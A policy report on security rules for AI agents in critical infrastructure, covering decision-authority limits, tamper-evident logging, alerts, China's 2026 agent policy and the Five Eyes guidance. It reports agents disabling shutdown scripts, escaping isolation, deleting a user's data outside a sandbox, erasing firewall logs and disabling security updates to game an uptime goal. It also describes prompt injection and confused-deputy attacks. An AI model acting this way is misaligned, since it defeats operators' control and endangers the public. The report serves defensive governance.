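# Security rules for AI in critical infrastructure: who may decide, how actions are traced and when people are warned

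## Critical infrastructure, AI agents and the three safeguards

Critical infrastructure means systems whose failure would seriously harm a country's economy, security or public safety, such as electricity grids, banks, telephone networks and railways. AI agents have begun to work inside these systems. An AI agent plans a series of steps and carries them out through software tools, for example by sending a command or a payment, whereas a chatbot only answers questions. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) describes agents as increasingly present in critical infrastructure and defence. The Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) wrote the guide with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance.

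Governments have responded with laws, policies and guidance that differ considerably in force and detail but repeatedly include three safeguards. The first is a decision authority boundary, which sets out what an agent may do alone, what needs a person's approval and what only a person may decide. The second is behaviour tracing, a record from which investigators can reconstruct what an agent did and on whose authority. The third is the risk alert, a warning sent to an operator, company or authority when behaviour or conditions cross a set threshold.

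### What counts as critical infrastructure

Each state decides for itself what counts as critical infrastructure. The US definition comes from a 2001 statute and covers systems and assets "so vital to the United States" that their loss would have a "debilitating impact" on security, the economy, public health or safety, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026). The British definition, in the National Protective Security Authority's *Critical National Infrastructure*, covers essential workers as well as facilities and networks, but only the critical elements within each sector.

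The lists overlap on energy, finance, transport, water, food and health, but differ elsewhere. *Critical Infrastructure Sectors*, the official list of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), has 16 entries, including dams, commercial facilities and critical manufacturing. The British list has no separate entries for those three, but it does have entries for space and data centres, which the American list doesn't list separately. Britain added data centres in September 2024, its first new designation since space and defence in 2015, according to ITPro's *Data centers will now be classed as critical national infrastructure*.

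These differences matter because a duty that covers "critical infrastructure" applies only to what the state classifies as critical. Even when the definition is settled, people can still disagree about whether a particular site meets it. The Congressional Research Service describes an early US database that grew from 160 assets in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006 and included petting zoos and water parks. A later priority list held 1,404 assets in May 2021.

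### Office computers and physical equipment

Office computing, or information technology (IT), stores and processes data. Operational technology (OT) monitors and controls physical equipment such as breakers, valves and signals. The US standards agency NIST counts industrial control systems, transportation systems and building automation as OT, and says every kind of critical infrastructure has some. The proportions of IT and OT vary. A bank uses OT for door locks and cooling systems, but its most serious risks are in its data and payments, while a power company's are in its equipment.

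NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) describes how much IT and OT differ. A technician can reboot a failing office server with little risk from the brief downtime. In OT, a reboot may be unacceptable because the process has to keep running, and operators plan outages days or weeks ahead. The main danger in IT is a delay to business, while in OT it includes loss of life, equipment or production. Some of that harm, such as the damage from an explosion, is irreversible, whereas staff can usually correct a wrong database entry.

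According to the NIST guide, OT components often stay in service for 10 to 15 years or longer, and many older ones lack encryption, password protection or even error logging. An operator who wants to limit or record an AI agent's commands may therefore have to do so in a layer between the agent and the machine. NIST also treats any security measure that impairs safety as unacceptable, which would rule out an approval step that delayed an emergency shutdown.

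### Predicting, recommending and acting

Rules for "AI" cover quite different uses. In a control room that runs a regional power grid, a predictive model estimates the next evening's demand. An assistant recommends starting a power station earlier, and an operator accepts or rejects the recommendation. An agent sends the start command itself.

The same language model (a system that learns from large amounts of text and generates more of it) can serve as an assistant or an agent, depending on the tools, outside data, memory and planning routine connected to it. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) describes the power sector's move from models for forecasting and optimisation towards agents that call specialist software and coordinate work over several steps. *TwinGridShield* (2026), a design for controlling such agents, gives examples of their tasks: querying the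 energy management system, summarising alarms, recalculating how output is divided among power stations, or preparing a request to switch equipment. Much of this is still analysis and preparation, but a wrong answer can become a physical action once the agent is connected to the equipment.

Speed adds to the problem. In an interview in *Agentic AI raises national resilience questions for governments and enterprises* (Horton, 2026), Jay Bangle, chief technology officer of TPXimpact, said that an autonomous system can take many actions in a short time and interact with other systems in ways that are hard to foresee. He said it can be difficult to reconstruct afterwards what happened or who is responsible.

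### Reading, proposing and executing

An operator can allow an agent to read data without allowing it to propose changes, or to propose changes without allowing it to execute them. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) distinguishes read tools, which fetch data such as weather forecasts or event logs without changing anything, from write tools, which send control commands, alter schedules or submit market bids. It recommends requiring simulation, rule checks or human confirmation before a write tool's action takes effect.

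Proposing an action falls between the two. *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) describes an arrangement in which agents cannot write to the infrastructure. An agent that identifies a repair hands it to a playbook, a fixed sequence of steps that engineers have already reviewed, tested and approved, and the playbook has the permission to act. This is somewhat less flexible, since a playbook can only do what its engineers anticipated.

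The governing principle is least privilege, which *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) defines as giving an entity the minimum privilege it needs for its stated function. This principle also applies to read access. An equipment description, supplier's document or alarm note in a control room may contain text that an attacker planted, and the agent may treat that text as an instruction, which security researchers call prompt injection. An agent with only read access cannot open a breaker, but it can leak what it reads or pass on a corrupted recommendation. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) therefore requires authorisation for both low-risk reads and high-consequence writes.

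### Setting the boundary of decision authority

An operator who does not want an agent to open a breaker without approval can write this rule into the agent's instructions, or configure the control system to reject any such command that arrives without a valid approval. The instruction works only if the model follows it, and prompt injection or a misreading can defeat it. The control system blocks the unapproved command whatever the agent has concluded, provided that the agent has no other way to open the breaker and cannot change the configuration.

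ASD's ACSC recommends both explicit "do-not-do" rules for the agent and hard constraints in the interfaces through which it calls other programs. Only the constraints count as a boundary. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of permission systems, does not class enforcement as deterministic if a language model generates the enforcement code, because such models can vary in their output and remain open to prompt injection. The survey also found no system whose designers had proved that its enforcement was correct, so enforcement by the system should not be assumed to be infallible.

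A working boundary takes several steps, and in the first, someone other than the agent sets the outer limit. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, 2026) presents a design in which the data's owner sets the maximum permissions, and an individual agent's policy can narrow them but never widen them. Millstone proves this property under stated conditions and tests the design with four models on mock-ups of two office systems. The tests do not cover write controls in live systems or durable human approval, which a grid operator would need most.

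Permissions therefore have to be checked at every call. ASD's ACSC warns that if a system evaluates permissions only at start-up, an attacker can exploit an outdated "allow" decision. Surapani and colleagues use the individual tool call as their unit of analysis for much the same reason. A valid password does not show whether this action, on this target, falls within what a particular person delegated.

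A well-formed command from an authorised agent can still overload a neighbouring power line. *TwinGridShield* uses the term "action blindness" for a mismatch between the action an agent proposes and the set of actions with safe consequences. A boundary for physical equipment therefore needs some check of the command's likely effect as well as the agent's rights.

Finally, ASD's ACSC advises organisations to classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and to let designers or operators, never the agent, decide when a person must approve an action. The agent will take many actions on its own. Others go through an approval gate, where the system blocks the action until an authorised person consents. The rest are reserved decisions, which only a person may make, whatever the agent recommends. China's 2026 policy on AI agents also uses three classes of decision.

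### Approving an action and supervising a system

"Human oversight" can mean two different jobs. A person "in the loop" must approve an action before it happens. A person "on the loop" watches a system that acts by itself, and can interrupt it or take over. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) assigns approval to high-consequence work, such as restoring service after a failure, and supervision to predictive maintenance and steady operation. It also allows full automation, within preset limits, where a grid must rebalance in milliseconds, too fast for a human to react.

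Approvers and supervisors tend to fail in different ways. Approvers who face a long run of requests may stop reading them; *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) lists user disengagement and "meaningless approvals" among the open problems of the approver's role. Supervisors may intervene too late, since an agent can act faster than a person can follow. A rule that requires oversight without specifying what kind, or how much time and information the overseer must have, therefore leaves the hardest decisions to the operator.

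### What a trace holds, and what it can prove

Surapani and colleagues describe each tool call by the authority behind it, its content and its context. Adding the approval and the outcome gives a reasonable minimum for a useful record:

- the chain of authority, from the person who set the task to the agent that made the call
- the operation, its target and the exact values, such as the number of a breaker or the amount of a payment
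- the scope of the agent's permission at that moment
- the time and session
- the source of the information that prompted the call, such as a user's request or the output of another tool
- the approval, with the name of the approver and the precise action approved
- what the receiving system then did

Investigators need the last two entries together because the executed action may differ from the one the person approved. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) singles out this risk. Recording more data does not always help, however. ASD's ACSC notes that agents' long chains of reasoning produce very large, repetitive logs from which it is hard to extract anything meaningful.

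A record is of little use if someone can quietly rewrite it. Many designs therefore use a tamper-evident log, which relies on hashes. A hash function turns any text into a short string of fixed length, and even a tiny change to the text produces a different string. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that authorises agents from a separate computer, every row of the log stores its sequence number, the hash of the row before it and its own hash. With SHA-256, a standard hash function, the rule for row *n* is:

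hash(*n*) = SHA-256( hash(*n* − 1), *n*, content of row *n* )

If someone edits row 40, its content no longer matches its hash. If they compute a new hash for row 40, row 41 still holds the old one, and the same mismatch recurs with each later row they update. Deleting a row leaves a gap in the numbering. A person with full control of the database could hide a change by recomputing every later row, so the operator should regularly save the newest hash somewhere that person can't reach. A rewritten chain will not match the saved hash.

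A hash chain protects only what was entered in the log. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers injected 28 omissions and fabrications into the log that an agent's own software kept. Hash chaining flagged none of them, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28. This is a single preprint with few cases, but the reasoning does not depend on the figures, because if a forbidden action never reaches the log, the hashes verify just as they would if the agent had complied. One authenticated record of a forbidden action, checked against a full list of the agent's permissions, can disprove a claim of compliance, but supporting the claim requires independent records that would have shown any violation. Infrastructure operators therefore have reason to record commands at the receiving system, and to deny agents write access to their logs, as ASD's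 ACSC recommends.

### Alerts that lead to action

An alert is meant to help during an event, while a trace helps afterwards. To be useful, an alert needs a trigger, a recipient and an expected action. For example, if an agent sends more than five switching requests in a minute, the shift operator receives a warning and suspends the agent's write access. The alert loses its value if any of these parts is missing. A warning sent to an inbox nobody reads has no real recipient, and an operator without the authority to stop the agent cannot take the expected action.

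Triggers can be fixed rules or departures from normal behaviour. ASD's ACSC suggests both, along with checking whether an agent's actions match what it states it will do. The threshold is hard to set. Sharma and Pursiainen warn that a continuous stream of alerts can overload operators and delay their response, so a more sensitive alarm may make a plant less safe.

Some problems need a response before a person can step in. ASD's ACSC recommends automatically restricting an agent's permissions when unexpected behaviour emerges. Industrial plants have long used a stronger version of this safeguard, the safety instrumented system, which NIST describes as a set of sensors, logic and actuators that brings a process to a safe state when it crosses predetermined thresholds. The system is often independent of the ordinary controls, so their failure does not disable it. Engineers have to choose the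 fail-safe state in advance, because stopping the process is not always the least harmful option.

Alerting public authorities is also difficult because much American infrastructure is privately owned. The Congressional Research Service observes that federal efforts often depend on owners' willingness to report incidents quickly, even when doing so harms their reputation or legal position.

### Laws, policies, guidance and standards

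The safeguards appear in documents with very different legal force. Laws such as the EU's AI Act create binding duties. As Sharma and Pursiainen explain, the Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them, but it does not prohibit fully automated operation. Government policy, such as China's 2026 document on agents, sets the direction for ministries and regulators, and its practical effect depends on what they do with it.

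Guidance is voluntary. Nine agencies from seven countries put their names to CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). The Five Eyes guide to AI agents followed on 1 May 2026, according to CISA (2026). It sorts risks into five categories, from excessive privilege to unclear accountability.

Sector-specific and cross-sector standards are also usually voluntary, but they are often more precise than legislation. The international standard ISO/IEC TS 8200, for instance, covers whether people can observe an AI system, take control from it and verify that they can do so. Such a standard can become binding in practice when a regulator, licence or contract requires it.

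## China's 2026 policy on AI agents

On 8 May 2026 three Chinese authorities jointly issued a policy on AI agents, the *Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents*. They were the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet; the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), which handles economic planning; and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, a commentary with a full English translation, describes the Opinions as the first Chinese policy to treat agents as a subject of regulation in their own right rather than as just another product built on language models.

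The Opinions are an industrial policy as much as a safety policy. According to Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026), they carry forward the State Council's "AI plus" programme for spreading AI through the economy and identify 19 typical uses for agents. Power dispatch is one of them. The Opinions therefore encourage grid operators to adopt agents, while also giving regulators the job of deciding where agents may work.

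### Three classes of decision

Item 6 of the Opinions divides decisions into those that only the user may take, those that need the user's authorisation, and those that the agent may take by itself. In the terms used earlier, these are reserved decisions, decisions behind an approval gate, and autonomous decisions. Users keep the right to know what an agent does on its own and to make the final decision about it, and an agent must not go beyond what its user has authorised.

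Item 6 calls for clear boundaries between the classes but doesn't draw them or say who should. It also doesn't explain how the user's final say works in practice, which depends heavily on timing. A dispatcher who learns at noon that an agent has changed the next day's generating schedule can change it back. If the agent has opened a breaker and cut power to a hospital, the dispatcher can restore the supply but cannot undo the interruption. For fast or irreversible actions, users need an alert to benefit from their right to know, and a way to stop the agent before it acts to exercise their final say. Item 6 mentions neither, although item 10, on intervention and blocking, partly fills this gap.

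The term "user" also fits infrastructure poorly. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026) gives phone assistants, device managers and cloud agents as its examples. The person who sets a task for one of these products is generally the one affected by the result. When a bank's agent assesses a loan, however, the bank is the user and the applicant bears the consequences. Item 6 gives the bank the final say over its agent and does not give the applicant any say. Households that depend on a grid operator's agent are in the same position as the applicant.

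### Built-in rules and verifiable records

Item 7 calls for "embedded rules and behavioral guardrails" that keep agents lawful in public, private and specialised settings. It does not specify whether those rules should be in the agent's prompt or in the equipment's controls, where they would be a firmer boundary. *汉坤具身智能数据合规与治理系列（四）*, a commentary by the law firm Han Kun on Mondaq, is more specific about machines that AI controls. It recommends safety rules, independent of the model, that limit what a machine may act on, where, how fast and with how much force.

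The item also proposes exploring blockchain and related technologies to make agents' behaviour verifiable and traceable in key uses. A blockchain is a log that several parties each keep a copy of, with an agreed procedure for adding entries. If one party rewrote its copy, the others would notice the mismatch.

A shared log is most useful when the parties have reason to distrust each other. A bank, a payment network and a software supplier may each want to blame the others for a wrong transfer, and with a shared log none of them controls the evidence. A grid operator that records its own agent's commands could get much the same protection from the simpler hash chain described earlier. Item 7 does not specify what a record must contain, how long an operator must keep it or who may inspect it.

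Attribution also requires knowing which agent acted and for whom. Item 4 proposes exploring registration platforms that would give agents digital identities and hold information about their developers, interfaces and compliance certificates. At the 2026 China National Computer Congress, Yu Rui of the Ministry of Public Security's First Research Institute argued for identities that others can recognise, verify and trace. He said an agent cannot bear legal responsibility, so the people, organisations or platforms behind it must. 李 (2026) reported his remarks in the China Youth Daily article *自主性不断增强 AI智能体如何守住安全边界*.

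Mondaq's *从《智能体新规》看AI智能体的风险防范与合规治理（下）*, the second part of a two-part legal commentary on the Opinions, gives companies a more concrete list. It advises them to record who granted each temporary permission, its scope, the reason, the time, the expiry date and how to revoke it. It also warns against letting a subordinate agent inherit all the permissions of the agent that called it. Otherwise, a payment agent that calls a document-reading tool could give that tool the power to make payments.

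### Warnings, intervention and blocking

Item 9 covers the supply chain, meaning the models, interfaces and add-on tools that an agent's operator obtains from others. It calls for security standards over an agent's whole life, and for work on a system for organisations to share information and publish timely risk alerts. The first part of Mondaq's legal commentary, *从《智能体新规》看AI智能体的风险防范与合规治理（上）*, describes a threat that such alerts might cover, in which a malicious server poses as an ordinary email tool and secretly copies every message to an attacker. If one bank discovers this, a prompt warning lets the others disconnect the tool before their messages leak too.

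Item 10, on the agent's own use and behaviour, calls for routine identification of risks, early warning and intervention, and for people and machines to review, intercept and block actions together. Its stated purpose is to prevent systemic risks, in which a failure spreads beyond where it began. Item 2 also calls for research to develop tools that detect abnormal behaviour and help to block it and recover from it.

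*How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters story in The Standard, describes the policy as requiring developers to improve these abilities. The translated text is weaker. It places the detection tools under technical development and states general aims for intervention. It does not specify a threshold for a warning, who should receive it or a time limit for a response.

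An operator would have to supply these. The second Mondaq commentary suggests monitoring unusual tool calls, the volume of data an agent sends outside, repeated failures, requests beyond its permissions and the rate at which people reject its proposals. A sudden rise in rejections may mean that the agent has started to malfunction, and a rate near zero may mean that the approvers have stopped reading the proposals.

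Blocking an agent in a physical system carries its own risks, because stopping it halfway through a switching sequence may leave equipment in a worse condition than finishing or never starting. The Han Kun commentary on Mondaq therefore recommends that the system enter a predetermined safe state when sensors conflict or conditions fall outside its tested range. For a power dispatch agent, that might mean holding the last approved schedule and handing control to the shift operator.

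### Permission to operate in sensitive sectors

The regulators' main tool is item 11, which bases the controls on an agent's use and possible impact. In "sensitive sectors and key industries", the cyberspace authorities and the sector's own regulator decide which uses to permit. They may apply filing requirements (the company registers its agent with the authorities), testing and product recalls under existing laws and security standards. For entertainment and office work, the Opinions rely on self-assessment, information reporting, platform rules and industry self-regulation.

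The item does not list the sensitive sectors. Geopolitechs expects that entry costs will rise as agents get closer to finance, transport, energy and several public services, and that companies in those sectors will have to show test results, third-party evaluations and traceability as well as a capable model. This is a commentator's prediction, but it fits the item's wording.

The Han Kun commentary notes that a filing covers a particular company, model version, function and set of test conditions, so a product built on a filed model may still fail to meet its obligations. For example, an energy company could connect a filed model to tools that the model's assessors never considered. To be useful, a filing for a dispatch agent would have to cover the agent's tools and permissions as well as its model, and the company would need to update the filing whenever any of these changed.

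China's capacity for testing is also incomplete, and regulators who want to make testing a condition of entry to the power sector will first need adequate tests. Wang Zhiwei, a division head at CAC's data and technology centre, said in September 2026 that regular specialist testing still had gaps, including for poisoned training data, back doors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails. The state broadcaster's news service reported his remarks in *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (央视新闻, 2026).

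A recall could also leave an operator without a system it needs. Customers can usually do without a recalled consumer product for a while, but a grid cannot go without dispatch. An operator who may have to withdraw an agent at short notice therefore needs trained staff or older software that can take over immediately, a need item 11 does not mention.

### The uses that the policy promotes

Items 15 to 33 list the 19 uses. Three of the four sectors considered here have their own entry, as the table shows. The table's last column concerns item 3, which supports writing mandatory standards in certain sectors and gives healthcare, transport, media and public security as examples.

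| Sector | Uses that the Opinions promote | Named in item 3 as a sector for mandatory standards |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | Power dispatch, electricity monitoring and grid maintenance (item 18) | No |
| Transport | Traffic safety supervision, emergency command, and monitoring and dispatch on roads, waterways and in airspace (item 19) | Yes |
| Finance | Risk control in credit approval, transaction monitoring and account security (item 21) | No |
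| Telecoms | No use for running networks | No |

The entries describe tasks without specifying which actions an agent may take on its own. "Power dispatching" could mean an assistant that recommends how much each power station should generate, or an agent that sends the instructions itself. The financial entry comes closest to describing autonomous action because it includes intercepting credit card fraud, which normally means stopping a payment within seconds. Emergency command in transport may be split between an agent that detects an accident and proposes a diversion, and an officer who decides whether to close the road.

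The 19 listed uses do not include telecom networks. Item 4 discusses an "intelligent internet" in which agents identify and communicate with one another, and recommends using IPv6, the newer system of internet addresses. It does not cover what a telecom company would want to know, such as whether an agent may reroute traffic or change a router's settings. Item 28, on information services, deals with online content, and item 32 refers only generally to the safe operation of urban infrastructure. The omission is surprising because MIIT, one of the three issuers, is also the telecoms regulator. It is not a ban, because the Opinions do not limit agents to the listed uses.

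A separate target puts pressure on officials to increase the adoption of agents. In August 2025 the State Council's "AI plus" document set a goal of over 70% adoption by 2027 for "new-generation intelligent terminals, AI agents, and similar applications", which the Cyberspace Administration of China repeated when it published the Opinions. Because the goal covers these applications together, China could meet it largely through smartphones and office assistants, without 70% of grid operators or banks running agents. The Opinions set no comparable target for tested approval gates or verified logs.

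### The AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0

On 14 September 2026, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, released more detailed guidance, the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). In its analysis of the previous version, Carnegie Endowment (2025) described TC260 as the country's most influential AI standards body. The new framework applies to AI generally, but it treats agents as a separate category of risk and devotes an appendix to them.

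It sorts the risks of agents into four groups, which a power dispatch agent can illustrate:

- Identity and permissions: an attacker steals the agent's credentials, or the operator has given it the right to switch equipment when it only needs to read measurements.
- Reasoning and planning: the agent misunderstands "reduce the load on this line" and disconnects customers when it could have shifted generation.
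- Tools: a forecasting service returns corrupted figures, and the agent plans around them.
- Memory: the agent stores a false capacity limit for a line and keeps using it in later tasks.

The framework's grading principle, which Appendix 1 develops, bases the level of risk on the AI's setting, level of intelligence and scale of use. A fraud filter at one small bank would presumably rank below the same filter in a national payment system. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean commentary, reports that there are five levels and that detailed rules for each industry will follow. The requirements for a bank and a grid operator would then differ mainly because of their grades and their industries' rules.

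OhmyNews describes Appendix 2 as requiring least privilege for agents and human approval for high-risk operations. A transfer of funds or a switching command needs human approval if the operator classes it as high-risk. The appendix also requires an operator who stops using an agent to revoke its credentials and end any processes it has left running.

Under Appendix 2, every agent receives its own identity, so that a bank's payment agent and its customer service agent do not appear in the logs under one shared account. According to 央视新闻, the framework's technical capabilities include traceability. The framework notes that the opaque reasoning of deep learning systems makes faults hard to trace and responsibility hard to assign.

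The framework calls for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response, and for AI to remain under human control at all times. According to 央视新闻, companies should have internal procedures for detecting, locating and dealing with problems. The principle does not specify who receives a warning or how quickly they must act. Those details differ greatly between an overloaded power line and a suspicious loan, which can wait until morning.

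### The security services' view

China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, raised different concerns in a September 2026 article for a CAC magazine. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports his warning that AI makes it easier to find weaknesses in computer systems and write malicious software, and that this could seriously endanger critical information infrastructure (the Chinese legal term for vital networks and information systems). The Standard adds that he named two American models, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber.

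Chen warned mainly about foreign intelligence agencies that use AI to gather sensitive data, and about Chinese users who put such data into foreign AI products. The Opinions focus more on domestic agents that exceed their permissions or get out of control. Requiring approval for switching commands would help with such agents, but would do little against an intruder who bypasses the agent or an engineer who pastes a network diagram into a foreign chatbot.

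Chen called for stronger security reviews and an AI supervision platform that would monitor risks and provide early warnings. China Daily's account does not specify whether grid operators and banks would have to send data to the platform or would only receive its warnings. He also wanted faster progress on laws covering AI research, development, use and oversight, arguing that the technology was outpacing existing laws. This is a fairly direct acknowledgement by the minister responsible for state security that policy documents are not enough.

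### What is binding

The Opinions are a policy document, as the first part of the Mondaq commentary notes. They set no fines or compliance dates, and many of their verbs are "explore", "encourage" and "study". Regulators will give them practical force by using item 11 under legal powers they already have or later acquire.

Wen Yuheng of the China University of Political Science and Law explained in 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that Framework 3.0 is voluntary guidance, but that regulators can use it as a yardstick when they supervise companies. A bank that ignored the advice on human approval would break no rule in the framework, but might have trouble defending itself after an unauthorised transfer.

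The binding duties come largely from older law that does not mention agents. The 2021 Regulations on the Security Protection of Critical Information Infrastructure cover important systems in sectors such as public communications, energy, transport and finance. Sector regulators identify which systems qualify. Operators of those systems must test security and assess risks at least once a year, and must report major incidents and threats to the sector regulator and the police. The Cybersecurity Law also requires network operators to keep network logs for at least six months.

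These duties apply to a designated system whether or not it uses an agent, and they cover telecoms, which the Opinions' list of uses leaves out. They do not specify who may make which decisions, so an operator could complete its annual test and keep its logs while still allowing an agent to open breakers without approval. A network log may record that a command arrived at 14:03, but not who authorised it or why.

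Ordinary liability fills some of this gap. The first Mondaq commentary warns that a company may face administrative or civil liability if it has neglected least privilege, access control or log audits, and that it may also lose a dispute because it cannot prove where an operation came from or who authorised it. This gives companies a reason to keep good records even where no rule specifies their form.

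According to The Standard, China has begun drafting a mandatory national standard for the safety of AI agents, which Brian Tse of the research group Concordia AI said would be the first of its kind in the world. If the national standard includes approval gates or minimum records, these would be required rather than just advised.

### The case for deploying while regulating

Geopolitechs summarises the Chinese approach as "deploy first, govern along the way". Its defenders reasonably argue that regulators learn which controls fail by watching agents in use, and that a rule written before anyone has run a dispatch agent may guard against the wrong errors. Delay also postpones benefits such as fraud prevention. The Opinions call for gradual deployment through representative uses, and Framework 3.0 supports regulatory sandboxes, controlled settings in which companies can make and correct mistakes.

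According to Geopolitechs, many Chinese experts also consider the more catastrophic accounts of agents exaggerated. They argue that people can impose hard limits through computing quotas, credit ceilings, access permissions and shutdown mechanisms. This is persuasive for a payment agent, because if the payment system itself rejects any transfer above 1,000 yuan, the agent cannot make a larger one even if it plans to.

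However, the argument assumes that the limits hold. TC260 cites industry reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts to continue a task, and of others that exploited flaws in their environment to escape isolation and break into real external systems. According to 李, Xu Ke of Tsinghua University told the computer congress about a smaller case in his own group. A student told an agent to reproduce a software flaw inside a sandbox, but the agent tried it on the student's work computer and deleted all the data there. This is an anecdote without technical detail, so it doesn't show how often such failures occur, but it illustrates why an operator should test a limit before relying on it.

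Deploying agents while regulating them is easier to defend when errors are small and reversible. A bank can let an agent flag suspicious transfers, compare the agent's choices with those of staff for six months, and then let it freeze small payments. A grid operator can begin by letting an agent read data and make recommendations. It should not test the agent's reliability by letting it control a regional network, because one bad command could affect millions of people. The Opinions favour gradual deployment but do not specify what evidence an operator should have before moving to the next stage.

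### Sorting real actions into the three classes

The main objection to item 6 is also its lack of detail. For example, a bank's agent might freeze a suspicious card payment or reject a mortgage application. Both fall under the financial risk control that item 21 promotes, but item 6 does not specify which class either belongs to. Freezing the payment is urgent and the bank can release it later, which favours letting the agent act. The mortgage decision can wait for a person, and the applicant may lose a home if the application is wrongly rejected. In a control room, starting a reserve power station might need approval, while restoring power to a line where a repair crew may be working should probably remain a human decision.

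These answers depend on reversibility, urgency and harm, none of which item 6 mentions. Two companies could read the item in good faith and put the same action in different classes, and a regulator would have no clear basis for correcting either.

Lawyers have begun to suggest tests, and the second Mondaq commentary proposes four levels of agent. The lowest only reads and summarises, the next drafts work that a person submits, and the third uses several internal systems or handles sensitive data. Agents at the highest level take actions with major legal, financial or safety effects, such as automatic payments, credit decisions and changes to production systems. For irreversible or high-risk work, the commentary recommends prior approval, review by two people or execution by a person.

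Unlike item 6, which classifies decisions, this classifies agents. It is more usable, but a top-level agent may perform hundreds of harmless actions a day, and requiring two signatures for each would encourage people to approve actions without checking them. "Automatic payment" also covers a refund of 5 yuan and a transfer of 5 million. An operator would need limits for individual actions, expressed as an amount, a list of equipment or a maximum change in output.

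Such limits are also easier to enforce than instructions in ordinary language. 李 reports that Wei Tao, Ant Group's chief technology security officer, told the congress that agents work mainly through natural language, whose ambiguity makes control boundaries hard to define. He urged particular caution in finance and medicine. The Han Kun commentary on Mondaq gives the example that telling a robot to "complete the purchase" does not authorise it to choose any supplier, accept any price and pay. The commentary proposes judging whether an agent has overstepped by examining the user's instruction, the purpose of the task, the company's own rights and the limits built into the product. That test is useful to a court after the event, but a control system that has to accept or reject a command in half a second needs a test it can calculate.

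Requiring human approval does not remove the difficulty either. In one scenario from the first Mondaq commentary, a compromised finance assistant relies on a forged invoice to recommend an urgent payment, and a manager who trusts its explanation approves it. The log shows a valid human decision, although the forged invoice in effect determined the outcome. The manager needed to check the invoice independently, for example by calling the supplier, but a rule that only requires approval does not ensure that this happens.

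A fair defence of item 6 is that a national policy covering everything from tourism to power grids cannot contain a workable test for each sector. Sector regulators know more about circuit breakers and loans than the CAC does, and item 11 gives them a role, but the defence holds only if they write the tests. On 15 July 2026, according to China Briefing, TC260 published a draft national standard on classifying and grading the security of AI applications. A grid operator can use the grade for a whole application to decide how strictly to control its dispatch agent, but must still decide, command by command, which actions the agent may take alone.

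## The Five Eyes guidance on AI agents

The Five Eyes guide of 1 May 2026, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, is mostly about engineering, which China's Opinions leave largely to regulators and companies. ASD's ACSC and its five partner agencies wrote it for the people who develop, sell and run agents, with separate advice for each stage from design to daily operation. According to *Multi Agency Guidance On Securing Agentic AI Systems*, a law firm's summary on Mondaq, the guide contains over 100 recommendations and is the first Five Eyes cybersecurity guidance specifically on agents.

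The guide mainly concerns agents built on language models. The agencies advise organisations to include these agents in their existing security programmes, because agents run on the same kinds of servers and networks as other software and face many of the same attacks. They also warn that rules designed for human staff do not always work for agents. A purchasing clerk might question a sudden request to change a supplier's bank details, while an agent with permission to make the change might do so without checking.

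### The procurement agent

The guide sorts risks into five categories: privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability. Privilege risk arises when an agent has more access than its work requires. In the agencies' example, a company uses an agent to approve purchases and correspond with suppliers. To reduce friction, the company gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contract files, and reviews those permissions only when it first deploys the agent. Over time, other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's output and accept its actions without checking them.

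An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow. The tool is low-risk by itself, but compromising it lets the attacker use the agent's privileges. The attacker uses carefully worded requests to get the agent to change contracts and approve payments, which an ordinary user could not do. No alert goes off, and the logs show a trusted agent doing its job, which delays detection.

Security specialists call this pattern a confused deputy. Someone with few rights tricks a program with many rights into acting for them. If the company had used separate agents for supplier emails and payments, the compromised tool would have exposed less. A payment system that checked each request against the rights of the person behind it would probably have refused the attacker. Better logs would have helped only after the attack, and only if they recorded the tool and the request behind each payment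 as well as the agent's name.

The scenario is hypothetical, and the agencies give no figures for how often such attacks succeed. But each of the company's mistakes also occurs in ordinary IT, which supports the agencies' view that existing security programmes should cover agents.

### Configuration, behaviour, structure and accountability

Design and configuration risks come from the way an organisation sets up a system. The guide's example is an agent that sorts customer support requests and looks up account details. The organisation adds another company's scheduling component without thoroughly reviewing its privileges, and grants broad access at start-up. An attacker who compromises the component can then use sensitive account functions, because the agent relies on saved authorisation decisions instead of checking every request. Weak barriers between agents also let the attacker reach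 the agents that handle billing and refunds.

As an example of behaviour risk, the agencies describe an agent that installs software patches and has broad write access to the company's devices. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, although the insider is outside the IT group that should have this power. However, the agent did what the insider asked, and the fault lies mainly in its permissions rather than its behaviour.

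A shorter example in the guide fits the category better. An agent told to maximise a system's uptime disables security updates because they require reboots. It meets its goal in a way its designers did not want, even though nobody attacked it or gave it a bad goal. Researchers call this specification gaming.

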